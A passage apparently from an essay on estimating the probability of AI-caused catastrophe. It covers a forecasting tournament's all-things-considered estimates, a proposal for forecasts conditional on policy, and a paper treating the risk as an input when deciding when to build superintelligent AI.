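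Another difficulty is that $p$ should be the risk if the government does nothing new, but Williams notes that the tournament asked for all-things-considered forecasts, so participants had to guess which precautions people would take. As with the ozone layer, a figure may be low because of the precautions it makes seem unnecessary. Williams suggests asking for separate estimates under different policies. These would give decision-makers the conditional probabilities they need, but forecasters would still have no record of extinctions to base them on.

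A decision-maker can also do without a single estimate. In a recent paper on when to build superintelligent AI, Bostrom treats the probability of catastrophe as an input and works out the best timing for values from 1% to 99%. This shows which decisions depend on the probability and at what values they change, so people can focus on whether the risk is above or below those values. For the limit on AI development, they would need to know only whether the risk is above 1%, but the tournament's two groups gave estimates on opposite sides of 1%, and months of argument hardly changed them.
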